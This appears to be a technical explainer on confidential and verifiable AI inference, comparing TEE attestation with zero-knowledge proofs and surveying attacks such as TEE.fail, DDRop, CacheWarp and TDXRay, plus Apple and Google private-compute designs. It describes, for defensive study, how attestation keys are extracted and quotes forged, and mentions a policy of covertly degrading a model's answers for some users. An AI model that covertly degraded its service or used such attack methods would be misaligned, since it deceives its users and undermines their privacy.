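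NEAR AI's gateway checked that each model server was a genuine, up-to-date TDX machine, but it had no list of approved software, so any such machine could pass, even one running a substituted model. A client program called Hermes addressed this by keeping its own list of approved software for each model. If NEAR AI changes the software, Hermes does not connect until someone has reviewed the change.

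Hermes also compares the model name in the service's response with the name the user requested. On 5 May, this check caught the live service using Qwen3.5-122B-A10B when the user had asked for DeepSeek-V3.1. A provider that ran another model but reported the requested name would have passed, unless the client could also check a hash of the weights.

*Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* is an audit of Venice by a developer who maintains an encryption tool for it. According to the audit, the registry was testing roughly twenty providers a day by August 2026. The audit also found that Venice's gateway ran a developer system as well, and that the attestation would not show whether someone had added a log-in key. The gateway compiled its code at start-up, partly from stored files, rather than running a fixed program covered by the quote. Venice's evidence did not cover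 the weights or the software that served them, so a user could verify parts of the route but not which model answered.

### What a proof covers instead

A proof needs few of these links because it covers the calculation itself, regardless of which gateway forwarded the reply or who could log in to the server. In Song's design, the commitment covers the weights, the number format, the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens, so a provider can't secretly substitute shorter instructions. The client's nonce stops the provider from passing off an old reply as a new one.

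Someone independent of the provider still has to vouch for the commitment, as Ticong notes. In the FlashProve test, the commitment was to a third party's 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, so the proofs do not cover the weights that Meta released. A TEE could show that a quantised model came from the original. In *Attestable Audits*, the TEE quantises the original model and attests to the hashes of both versions. Someone would still have to test whether the two behave alike.

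A proof also can't show that the information in the prompt is true. If the doctor's service looks up a patient's blood results, the proof can show which numbers the model read, but not that they belong to that patient. Song explicitly excludes the truth of such outside data.

Identifying the weights also does not show how the whole service behaves. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a policy that Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 for its model Fable. A classifier, a program that sorts requests into categories, would look for people using Fable to develop frontier language models. If it found any, Anthropic would degrade Fable's performance without telling them. A proof limited to Fable's weights would not cover the classifier. Song's design also leaves out external classifiers, although a provider could publish a separate commitment for one. An attestation measurement,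 by contrast, can cover the classifier and all the other software around the model, but users benefit only if someone they trust can inspect that software.

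## What happens when the attacker can touch the machine

An attestation can identify a model only if the processor keeps its signing keys secret. In September and October 2025, university researchers extracted such keys from Intel servers by attaching cheap devices to the memory. Intel and AMD do not dispute the findings, but they say they do not promise that their server TEEs will protect against someone who can open the machine. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) describes physical attacks as out of scope for SEV-SNP and rules out a fix. Intel decided not to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a recognised security flaw.

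Many services nevertheless use TEEs so that their users don't have to trust whoever holds the machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) gives the example of blockchain networks that let anyone join with a server in any location, as long as its attestation passes. Users of such a network know nothing about the server's owner and rely on the hardware instead.

Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a cloud company that operates the hypervisor, but relies on the same company not to tamper with the hardware. Even in an ordinary cloud, it therefore protects the doctor's summary service from an engineer who logs in to the server, but not from the same engineer using a probe on the hardware.

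### Why encrypted memory can still reveal secrets

A server processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules. The encrypted value depends only on the data, the address and the key, so the same data at the same address always produces the same value until the key changes. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

If a program repeatedly writes either "yes" or "no" to one address, someone watching the encrypted traffic sees only two values and can tell when the answer changes. If they learn what one value stands for, they can read every later answer. Intel (2026) compares this encryption to a codebook, with a separate book for each 16-byte block of memory. Intel says the encryption protects data from a physical attacker who sees it once, for example after a reset, but not from one who watches it change.

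Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, resisted these attacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that this version mixed in a value that changed with every write, so the same data encrypted differently each time. It could also detect altered data (integrity protection) and old data that an attacker had put back (replay protection). These protections need extra storage because the processor has to track a changing value for every line of memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave them up on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. With 64-byte lines, the processor would have had to track about 17 billion values instead of 8 million.

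Intel offers an optional mode for servers that stores a short authentication code with each line of memory. The code helps to expose altered data but not replays. It depends on the encrypted data and the address, with no counter, so if an attacker restores an old line along with its old code, the two still match. The codes take up space that the memory would otherwise use for correcting errors, which makes the server less reliable. Programs can protect particular secrets by mixing in random values that change with each write, but that takes more storage.

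### Four attacks in a year

All four attacks use an interposer, a device between the processor and its memory. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory module.

| Attack | Disclosed | Systems affected | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX quotes |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to SGX-protected memory |
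| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX quotes |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $200 | Control of TDX virtual machines |

**WireTap.** SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built a passive interposer, which only records traffic, from second-hand electronics and used it to extract an SGX attestation key. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they then used a forged quote to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain for private data, and received a secret that its trusted machines share. They advised such networks not to admit arbitrary machines as trusted members.

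**Battering RAM**, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, actively interferes with the memory by making two addresses lead to the same physical location. The attacker can then reach protected data through an address that should have no access to it. Intel says its optional integrity mode gives some extra protection against this, and lists the mode for 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. The researchers attacked 3rd-generation machines.

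**TEE.fail.** The WireTap team extended its work to DDR5 memory, which current servers use. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. An earlier study had estimated that the equipment for such attacks cost about $170,000, which supported the common argument that only a well-funded laboratory could carry them out. Chuang and colleagues carried out their attack for less than $1,000 and say hobbyists could do the same.

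They also attacked AMD's Zen 5 processors, which have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. The feature does not hide the signals on the wires, so the team was able to extract a program's own signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine. They did not extract the key that signs AMD's attestation reports, so the result is less far-reaching than the one on Intel.

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes a device that silently discards some writes, so the processor keeps reading old data as if it were current. On TDX, the researchers gained full control of protected virtual machines and could forge attestations. The effect on SEV-SNP was more limited. Both chipmakers again replied that physical attacks were out of scope.

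TEE.fail and DDRop require control of the server's software as well as physical access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that a TEE.fail attacker must first compromise the kernel, the core of the operating system. A visiting repair technician may not be able to do that, but a dishonest owner already controls the hardware and the host's software, so the requirement offers no protection on a network of strangers' machines.

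### How one stolen key produces false quotes

On an Intel server, the provisioning certification key (PCK) certifies the attestation key that signs quotes. Chuang and colleagues extracted the PCK from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated as fully up to date. They could then create their own attestation keys, certify them with the PCK, and sign quotes with any contents. SGX and TDX both depend on the PCK, so extracting that one key let them forge quotes for either.

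Suppose an attacker with a stolen PCK receives a request from the doctor's software. The attacker fills in the approved measurements, the doctor's nonce and a hash of the attacker's own public key, then signs the result. The signatures lead to Intel's root certificate and every comparison succeeds, although no trust domain exists. The doctor's software then encrypts the patient's history with the attacker's public key.

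If the doctor's software accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can impersonate the server with a key stolen from a different machine, even one in someone's basement. The attacker still has to intercept the doctor's connection to the service, which is easy for the operator and harder for anyone else. Intel can revoke a stolen key, but only after somebody discovers the theft.

Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation without breaking a GPU. They obtained a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own, together with a forged TDX quote. Software inside the virtual machine would normally check that the attested GPU was the one doing the work, but the software described in the forged quote wasn't running. The team demonstrated the attack on a programming notebook host and a language model front end, both built with dstack, Phala's toolkit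 for running programs in TDX. Both applications passed NVIDIA's check while their workloads ran without TEE protection. With the same attack, the operator of the doctor's service could read every prompt and answer with any model.

Model owners face a similar risk. An attacker could use a forged quote to get a key broker to release the key to a model's encrypted weights, then decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer.

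An attacker can also take secrets directly from an application, so better protection for Intel's signing enclaves would not be enough. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from Secret's own enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key, without using the stolen PCK.

### Guarded buildings and evidence of location

Chipmakers recommend keeping the server where attackers can't reach it. Large cloud companies already do this. *Physical integrity*, by a Ritual developer, describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. An outsider would struggle to install an interposer there unnoticed. An insider might need only minutes, since Schneier calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack and *Physical integrity* puts it at about 15 minutes. The user therefore has to trust the cloud company to choose and supervise its staff well, and not to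 carry out the attack itself.

The user also needs to know that the server is in such a building, which an ordinary quote does not show. The Ritual developer points out that anyone could run Google's published firmware on a TDX machine at home and get a quote that looks the same as one from Google.

Google has since addressed the problem for TDX with a public registry of its host machines, described in *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*. Each quote comes with a certificate from Intel that contains a unique identifier for the processor, and the client looks up that identifier in the registry. An attacker can't change the identifier without invalidating Intel's signature, so a quote forged with a key from a machine outside the registry fails the check. A second check ties the quote to one customer's virtual machine.

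A key stolen from a machine in the registry would defeat both checks. The registry entry gives the machine's region and the date Google last provisioned its certificates, but it does not prove that the machine is still there. Flashbots, which builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, has added the registry check to its attestation library and acknowledges that its users must now also trust the hosting provider.

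**Platform Ownership Endorsement.** Google's registry covers only Google's machines. Intel has designed a general version. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes it as a signed statement that a particular processor belongs to a named owner. The signer is the owner, a cloud provider or another company that manages the machines, not Intel. Someone with a server in a garage could also sign one, so the user has to decide in advance whose signatures to accept. The endorsement also does not show how well the owner guards the machine.

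The format was still a draft in July 2026, but Intel had released free tools for creating and checking endorsements. Flashbots would prefer this system because any hosting company could adopt it, but chose Google's check because it was ready to use. The Ritual developer knew of no equivalent for AMD.

Bronk and colleagues provide no way to revoke an individual endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years unless the signer chooses another period. Resetting the processor gives it a new identity that the old endorsement does not cover, but a thief who had kept the old key and a copy of the old endorsement could still present them together. To stop this before the endorsement expired, Intel would have to revoke the key's certificate, or the signer would have to revoke the certificate behind the endorsement.

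In Proof of Cloud, a project by a group of companies that includes Secret, Phala and iExec, witnesses confirm that a particular machine is in a particular data centre. zkVerify (2025) reports that the first such ceremony covered five machines at two hosting companies, OVH and Leaseweb. Users have to trust the witnesses and the data centre's security, and trust that nobody has moved the machine since.

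The group plans two further levels. One would add cryptographic evidence, and the other would monitor machines continuously. The first is based on an academic design, also called *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which combines the chipmaker's attestation with a separate security chip that the data centre's owner vouches for. Phala advertises that anyone can confirm the location of every machine and detect relocated hardware immediately. The Ritual developer, whose company uses Phala's service, found in 2026 that only the witness level was operating and that the public could not yet search the registry.

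A service can also approve processors individually and accept quotes only from those on its list. Chuang and colleagues describe this as stricter than checking a server's location and report that several blockchain services are introducing both measures. According to the Ritual developer, every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so. On Secret, servers in Microsoft's cloud can join without individual approval, while others must be on a list or be approved by a vote. Users now depend on whoever maintains the list, and many of these networks set out to avoid that kind of gatekeeper.

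None of these measures helps a company that licenses its model to a hospital it doesn't fully trust. The company knows where the server is and can approve its processor, but the hospital's staff can open the case. Google's plan to install confidential TPUs in customers' data centres raises the same problem, because the TPUs' protection depends partly on an AMD processor, and AMD excludes physical attacks from its threat model.

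### Physical access to a prover

A proof is designed to be secure even against the machine's owner, so an interposer on the prover's memory doesn't help anyone make a false reply verify. This advantage over attestation matters most for old records. Suppose the hospital has stored signed replies from a TEE for several years and then learns that someone stole the processor's PCK. The thief could have forged a quote for any nonce and signed any reply, so an auditor could no longer tell genuine records from false ones unless an independent party had recorded them before the theft. If the hospital had stored proofs instead, the auditor could still rely on them.

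A proof does not keep prompts and weights private. FlashProve's prover handles readable weights on an ordinary server, so the server's owner can copy them without an interposer. A provider could run the prover inside a TEE to keep the data private, but the physical attacks would apply again. If one succeeded, the attacker could read the patients' histories and the proofs would still pass.

### What would settle the dispute

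Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change its memory encryption through microcode, the processor's updatable internal instructions. A lasting fix therefore needs new processors that encrypt the same data differently each time. DDRop shows that they would also have to detect when memory returns old data. SGX on personal computers had both protections, but it is not yet known whether they can protect a terabyte of memory without slowing inference too much.

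Intel has not announced such a design. In October 2026, *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the company would concentrate on TDX and add trusted connections to accelerators, better attestation and quantum-resistant cryptography. The additions did not include a new form of memory encryption.

If a chipmaker builds one, independent researchers could repeat all four attacks on a fully loaded server and measure a language model's speed with the protection on and off. If the processor passed, the chipmaker would have grounds to include these attacks in its stated scope. For existing servers, the most useful test would be to have a team with ordinary staff access try to install an interposer in a working data centre without anyone noticing.

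## Errors in the parts that must be trusted

An interposer needs physical access, but an attacker who finds a mistake in a processor or its firmware may only need to control the host's software, which the cloud operator already does. Proofs can also fail because of mistakes in the mathematics or in the program that checks the proofs. The table lists each approach's trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for its guarantee to hold.

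| Approach | Trusted part | What an error could allow |
|---|---|---|
| TEE | Processor chip | The host reads or changes protected memory |
| TEE | Microcode | The host changes how the processor carries out instructions |
| TEE | Firmware | False measurements, or access to protected memory |
| TEE | Drivers | Data reaches the GPU unprotected |
| TEE | Guest operating system | An intruder gets in over the network |
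| TEE | Inference server | A malicious request takes over the server |
| TEE | Attestation service | A client accepts a bad quote |
| Proof | Protocol | A false proof passes even if the code follows the protocol |
| Proof | Hardness assumption | Someone forges proofs by breaking the hash function |
| Proof | Specification | A valid proof covers the wrong computation |
| Proof | Verifier code | The program accepts a proof that the protocol would reject |

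The prover isn't on the list because a faulty prover cannot make a correct verifier accept a false statement. But a prover that masks its values incorrectly can leak the weights, so the model's owner still has to trust it.

One faulty part is often enough to defeat a TEE. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who takes over a confidential virtual machine also undermines the protection of its GPU, because the virtual machine has the privileges to configure the GPU.

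### Attacks on TEEs through software

**Corrupted memory.** A protected program relies on reading back the last value it wrote. In November 2023, researchers from CISPA and Graz University of Technology disclosed CacheWarp, an attack on AMD SEV that could make the program read an older value instead. A processor holds recent writes in a cache before copying them to memory, and the hypervisor could run an instruction that discarded them before they were copied. If a login program writes "wrong password" over a value that happened to mean success, and the hypervisor discards that write, the attacker gets in. The researchers logged in to a protected machine without its password and gained full administrative access. AMD issued a microcode patch for its third-generation EPYC processors, the first with SEV-SNP, but not for older generations, whose versions of SEV are not designed to protect the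 integrity of memory.

**Forged microcode.** AMD processors should accept a microcode update only if AMD has signed it. In February 2025, Google researchers revealed that the signature check relied on a function that is secure only with a secret key, and that AMD had used an example key from a public standards document. Anyone with administrative control of the host could therefore write an update that the processor accepted as AMD's. The researchers demonstrated this with an update that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. If a virtual machine relied on that instruction to generate encryption keys, the host could guess them. AMD fixed the check with new microcode and firmware, and customers can use SEV-SNP's attestation report to see whether a machine has the fix.

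BadAML, published in 2025, exploits the small programs that a host can put in the tables describing a virtual machine's hardware. The guest operating system runs these programs with full privileges. The attack uses one to overwrite the guest's memory and run arbitrary code. Memory encryption doesn't stop it, because the guest itself does the writing. The attack also doesn't show up in the attestation quote if the quote's measurements leave out the tables. The chip works as designed, so the fix has to be made in the guest's software. BadAML proposes confining the table programs to memory that the guest already shares with the host.

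StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5, became public in January 2026. A program uses a stack pointer to find its temporary values and the place to resume after a subtask. By switching a processor setting at the right moment, the host can make the processor miscalculate this pointer inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine, which changes what the program does next. AMD has issued microcode patches.

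In the doctor's summary service, any of these attacks could let the operator read patients' histories and alter the summaries while the quote remained valid. The operator could also sign the altered summaries with the service's own key.

The software that runs on the chip needs the same scrutiny. In November 2025, vLLM's developers fixed a flaw that could let a malicious request corrupt the server's memory and possibly run code. A server running a genuine, unmodified copy of the vulnerable version would still have passed attestation. The software that checks attestations can also contain errors. Phala's, for example, failed to verify NVIDIA's and Intel's signatures.

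### The review of NVIDIA's GPU protection

In their review of the H100, presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, Gu and colleagues also looked for weaknesses in the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. They recorded what the drivers exchanged with the GPU, replaced a library that the closed software uses for encryption, and read the shared staging memory from the hypervisor, as a dishonest host could. They identified six routes for data and commands.

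The most serious findings concern the route that carries the driver's commands to the GPU's managing processor. NVIDIA encrypts the content of each command but leaves most of the surrounding information readable, including the pointers that show which command comes next. The address table for this area begins with its own address, so a host can easily find it by scanning memory in 4,096-byte steps for a location that contains its own address. The host could then follow the driver's activity and might be able to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the pointers, but it could not write a new command without the session key.

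The route that wipes GPU memory has a similar weakness. The driver signs its wiping commands, so the host can't alter them, but the completion signal is unprotected. The host could watch the wiping and tamper with that signal. On a third route, the signals that start work are also unprotected, though the GPU checks the signature on the commands.

Gu and colleagues did not recover any prompts or weights, but they could not trace the closed CUDA path that carries them. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team but do not list any fixes. The only related change they describe is that newer drivers have two separate keys for wiping memory. The drivers sign commands with one key and do not use the other, which is apparently meant for encryption.

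Another attack on GPUs, GPUBreach, uses Rowhammer, a technique that reads rows of memory cells so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Its developers used a card with GDDR6 memory, which many workstation and gaming cards use, and flipped bits in the tables that control which parts of the GPU's memory each program can access. The H100 uses stacked memory with a different physical layout and built-in error correction, which repairs single flipped bits. An attacker would have to work out which rows are neighbours and flip enough bits at once to defeat the correction. The attacker would also need to run a program on the same GPU, and NVIDIA's confidential mode normally gives the whole GPU to one customer. These obstacles don't rule out a version for data-centre GPUs, and the H100 has no memory encryption or cryptographic memory check that would expose the flipped bits.

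### What an observer can learn from encrypted inference

An attacker can also learn about a prompt without breaking into anything, by watching how the system behaves.

**Message length.** Encryption hides the content of a message but usually not its length. Many services send each token as soon as the model produces it, so an observer can work out the length of each token. In 2024, researchers at Ben-Gurion University trained a language model to guess the text from the sequence of lengths. It reconstructed 29% of AI assistants' replies and identified the topic of 55%. The attack works from anywhere on the network, and a TEE does not prevent it. A provider can pad every message to the same size, which adds traffic, or send tokens in groups, which adds delay.

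**Timing.** The number of decode steps reveals the length of the reply. Some servers also save the results of recent prompts to avoid repeating work. If two customers share these saved results, one can try an opening sentence and infer from a fast response that the other has already sent it. Gu and colleagues found a smaller leak in their record of 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU's managing processor. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so a host that times a transfer can estimate its size. The researchers recommend making all transfers take equally long or adding random delays.

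**Memory access.** The host can observe which parts of memory a program uses even if it can't read them. TDXRay, a 2026 attack by researchers at UC San Diego, CISPA and Google, used this against the tokenizer, the program that splits a prompt into tokens. A tokenizer looks up pieces of text in a table, so the memory locations it accesses depend on the words. By monitoring the processor's cache from the host, the researchers reconstructed users' prompts to TDX virtual machines word for word, without breaking any encryption. For the doctor, this would be as bad as an engineer reading the patient's history. To prevent this, the service could use a tokenizer that accesses the same memory locations for every prompt, or the doctor's software could split the text itself and send only tokens.

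These leaks threaten privacy but do not help anyone forge a reply.

### Mistakes in proof systems

*If It Compiles, It Is Correct*, a guide to Lean by the engineering company LambdaClass, describes a pattern of small arithmetic errors, off-by-one mistakes in constraints, and rare cases that thousands of tests miss. The clearest examples come from proof systems that protect money. In 2018, a cryptographer working on Zcash, a digital currency with private payments, found that its public parameters contained extra values that would let someone forge proofs and create coins from nothing. The error came from the published protocol, and expert reviewers had missed it for years. The developers fixed it before announcing it. They found no sign that anyone had used it, but they could not be certain because the proofs hide the amounts in private payments.

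**Fiat–Shamir errors.** The Fiat–Shamir method is safe only if the hash covers everything the prover must fix in advance. If a programmer leaves out the prover's polynomial, a cheating prover could learn the random value before choosing the polynomial, as in the earlier sum-check example. In 2025, the Solana blockchain's system for confidential token transfers had an error of this kind. Its developers had left some values out of the hash, so an attacker could have forged proofs to create tokens. They patched the error within days and knew of no theft.

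Even a correct hash is dangerous if it chooses the small sample that a proof checks. *Seal, Then Sample* proves a few randomly chosen blocks of a model. If a hash chooses them, a provider can keep changing its commitment until the hash selects only blocks it computed honestly. Song reports that this takes 12.5 milliseconds, so the scheme needs randomness from an outside source. Song's own system compensates for such retries by taking more samples. If half of one category of computation is false and the system takes 105 samples from that category, a single attempt has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁵ chance of passing. The chance that any of 2⁶⁴ attempts passes is about 1 in 2⁴¹.

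In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov demonstrated an attack on a proof system based on GKR, the layer-by-layer protocol behind many language model proofs. Whichever hash function the system uses, someone can design a program that computes that function, then get the system to accept a proof of a false result for that program. An ordinary language model does not compute the hash function, so the attack does not carry over directly, but it shows that the usual assumption about hash functions can fail in a practical protocol.

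**Assumptions about codes.** Some configurations of Song's newer prover open 72 or 100 random places in a commitment. These numbers are enough only under an assumption about error-correcting codes that Song calls provisional. With 72 places, the proven bound on a forgery's chance of passing is about 1 in 2⁶⁰, which is too high against an attacker who can try many hashes. Opening 128 places lowers the bound to 1 in 2¹⁰⁶ and hardly changes the proving time.

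**Arithmetic errors.** Numbers in a finite field wrap around, so a missing limit can let a false calculation pass. Solberg built two forgeries to test for this. One changed every token a small test model generated. The other gave a false score to the router, which chooses experts. The verifier rejected both, but slightly looser limits would have let them through. Solberg's tests also corrupt each message of a proof in turn to confirm that the verifier detects the change, but such tests catch only the errors their designer thought of.

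**Errors in the specification.** *Hollow-LLM Attack*, by Gong, Liu and Li, exploits a gap in what the proof covers. If the architecture is public but the weights are secret, a provider can commit to weights that are mostly zero or follow a simple pattern, so that the model looks large but needs little computation. The proof is still valid because the reply does come from the committed weights. This is another reason for an independent party to vouch for the commitment.

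Outsiders can't check Attestable's system for these errors until the company publishes its design. NVIDIA's closed firmware and drivers make TEEs hard to check too. Many more attacks on TEEs are known, but researchers have studied TEEs for a decade, while FlashProve and Sable date from November 2026. The lack of known forgeries against FlashProve and Sable is therefore weak evidence that they contain no errors.

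### What FlashProve's Lean proofs cover

FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to reduce the risk of an error in the protocol. Help Net Security reports that they proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. That verifier is slow, so users would normally run a faster one written in C++. Both verifiers gave the same result on every test proof, but Infobae notes that the C++ code has no formal guarantee. The C++ verifier might accept a forged proof that the Lean verifier would reject, so an auditor could use the Lean verifier for any disputed reply.

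The paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code are three separate descriptions of FlashProve, and Anthropic does not promise that they match. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person has to judge whether the definitions describe the intended system. FlashProve includes an interactive visualiser to help with this review. The prover has no formal checks, so reviewers have to audit its code in the ordinary way.

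According to Song, the Lean proofs cover single requests, and nobody has yet formalised zero knowledge for batches. FlashProve reached its reported speed with batches of 24, so the formal guarantee that the weights stay secret does not fully cover how a provider would probably use FlashProve.

Other teams describe similar limits. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal used Anthropic's Claude to formalise the main theorems behind VEIL, a tool from Succinct that adds zero knowledge to proofs and relies on thirty pages of new arguments. Dalal considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not a replacement for thorough expert review. Song's Lean proofs contain 696 definitions and theorems, but they do not connect the abstract constraints to the program that builds them. Song also tested the floating-point rounding rules only by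 experiment.

Anthropic also excluded leakage through proving time from FlashProve's guarantees. If the prover takes longer for some hidden values than for others, a customer who sends many chosen prompts and times the proofs might learn something about the weights. Song's design goals require that secrets not affect a proof's size, when it arrives or whether the prover fails to produce it. A provider could hide differences in proving time by releasing every proof after the same fixed delay, as long as the delay was longer than the slowest proof takes.

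### Recovering from an error

To repair a TEE, the chipmaker has to write a patch, the cloud operator has to install it on every affected machine, and clients have to start rejecting older versions. Clients may be slow to do this. In 2022, researchers found that attestation still rated vulnerable SGX machines as trusted months after the flaws became public. Patches cannot fix some errors, such as the loss of a key that the manufacturer fused into the chip.

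Patching does not restore confidence in replies generated before the patch. Saved quotes include version numbers, so the hospital could identify the summaries that came from vulnerable machines. But it could not tell which of them an attacker had altered, just as it could not after the theft of a key.

Correcting a verifier is simpler if the protocol is sound. The developers publish a new version, and anyone who kept the old proofs can recheck them to tell the genuine ones from the forged. Checking a million FlashProve proofs at 21 seconds each would take about 243 days on one processor thread, but an auditor could divide them among many machines. Users would also have to install the new verifier. According to Ticong, FlashProve's code is unmaintained, so a service that adopted it would need its own team to write the fix.

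An error in the protocol takes more work to correct, because the old proofs no longer count as evidence. The provider would have to prove the replies again, which is possible only if it still has the weights, the prompts and the other inputs. At FlashProve's speed, re-proving a million requests would take one H100 about 108 days. Keeping patients' histories for years in case of such an error would also create a privacy risk.

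With either approach, fixing a flaw does not make leaked data secret again. A patient's history stays exposed after AMD or Intel fixes the processor, as do a model's weights after the owner corrects the prover code that revealed them.

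## Who can see the prompts and the weights

Leaked data can't be made secret again, so the doctor needs to know in advance who will be able to read the patient's history. Proofs and trusted execution environments (TEEs) are not interchangeable here. A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the verifier, but the prover must run the model on the prompt, so whoever operates the prover can read the history. A TEE is meant to hide the history from the operator, but its evidence about the weights is only as reliable as the hardware.

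The table shows who can read what if everything works as intended. The operator is the company that runs the machines.

| Arrangement | Who can read the prompt and the reply | Who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosting | User and operator | Model owner and operator |
| TEE | User | Model owner |
| Proof from an ordinary server | User, operator and anyone who checks the proof | Model owner and operator |
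| Proof generated inside a TEE | User and anyone who checks the proof | Model owner |

The table includes people who check a proof because they need the prompt and the reply to check it. A hospital that gives an auditor a proof of the doctor's summary must therefore also hand over the patient's history.

The TEE rows are correct only if the user and the model owner encrypt their data so that the operator can't decrypt it, and if the code inside the TEE leaks nothing. Generating a proof inside a TEE offers the most protection, but the provider has to compute the proof and also accept the slowdown of confidential mode.

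### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's phones and computers run small models on the device and send harder requests to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the end-to-end encryption used for messages won't work here, because a large model needs unencrypted data. Apple instead built servers with its own chips and a cut-down operating system based on the iPhone's and the Mac's. The servers have no remote log-in or general-purpose logging, and they delete each request after answering it.

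Before sending a request, the user's device does the following:

1. It gets a short list of available servers and checks their certificates, which Apple issues after inspecting the hardware.
2. It compares each server's attested measurements with the software releases in a public transparency log.
3. It encrypts the request to the keys of the servers that pass.

Unlike Intel and AMD, Apple includes physical attacks in its threat model. It photographs the components of each server at high resolution during manufacturing, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Apple's staff check the servers again at the data centre while an outside observer watches.

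Apple also assumes that an attacker might break into a server, and tries to stop the attacker from targeting a particular user. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address. Each request carries a single-use credential that Apple signed without seeing it, so Apple can verify the credential but cannot link it to a user. Since the device encrypts the request for only a few servers, one compromised server can read only a small share of the traffic. An attacker would have to compromise much more of the system to target the doctor's requests.

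Outsiders can inspect the software image of every production release, along with source code for some of the security-critical parts. Apple publishes each image within 90 days of logging its measurements. A harmful release could therefore run for weeks before anyone outside Apple could examine it, although Apple could not remove the log entry unnoticed. Apple also offers a security guide, rewards for reporting flaws and a virtual research environment that runs the server software on a Mac, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher used this environment in 2026 to find a serious flaw that undermined PCC's privacy guarantees, and received $150,000.

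A software image can't show whether Apple follows its procedures for installing servers. Independent auditors examine those procedures, and Apple has published their reports every three months, including one for the period ending 30 April 2026.

### Private Cloud Compute in Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple announced that it would run some PCC requests on Google Cloud. The servers use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode (Blackwell models, according to NVIDIA) and Google's Titan security chip. For these requests, Apple no longer makes all the chips or controls the building, so it has to get equivalent protection from other companies' parts.

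Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several additions to ordinary confidential computing. Apple keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, to reduce the risk of tampering in the supply chain. For components that could leak user data, the attestation must trace back to at least two independent manufacturers. If one of them is Intel, someone with a stolen Intel key would still have to forge the other manufacturer's evidence. A separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys, away from the software that handles incoming requests.

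Apple also counts the host's software as part of the trusted computing base, although TDX is meant to protect a virtual machine even from a malicious host. One reason is that the host could use side-channel attacks to infer secrets from timing or memory access. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Apple and Google developed an open-source version of the host software so that outsiders can inspect it.

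A user's device accepts only software that Apple has cryptographically approved, wherever the server is. Apple promised to publish all the compiled software, provide research tools and give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode, but it had not finished doing so in June. It planned to phase in the full set of protections on the new servers during a summer preview and update its security guide later in the year. Until that update, researchers have less information about these servers than about the ones built on Apple's own chips.

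### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute service handles requests that are too demanding for a phone. Google's *Private AI Compute* lists two early uses on Pixel phones: timely suggestions from a feature called Magic Cue and summaries of recordings. Each request passes through another company's relay, which hides the phone's IP address, to a server in an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine. That server sends it to Google's TPUs.

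Google's technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the TPUs' protection as comparable to that of a typical TEE. Nobody can open a command line on these machines, and only attested software runs on them. The brief predates the TPU 8tx, which Google and AMD call the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing, according to TechRadar.

At launch, the phone checked less than an Apple device does. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, an audit by the security company NCC Group, trace the steps:

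- The phone's software contains a public key and encrypts its data so that only the holder of the private key can read it.
- A Google service called Keystore holds the private key, and uses it only for a server with a valid authorisation token.
- Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network, issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

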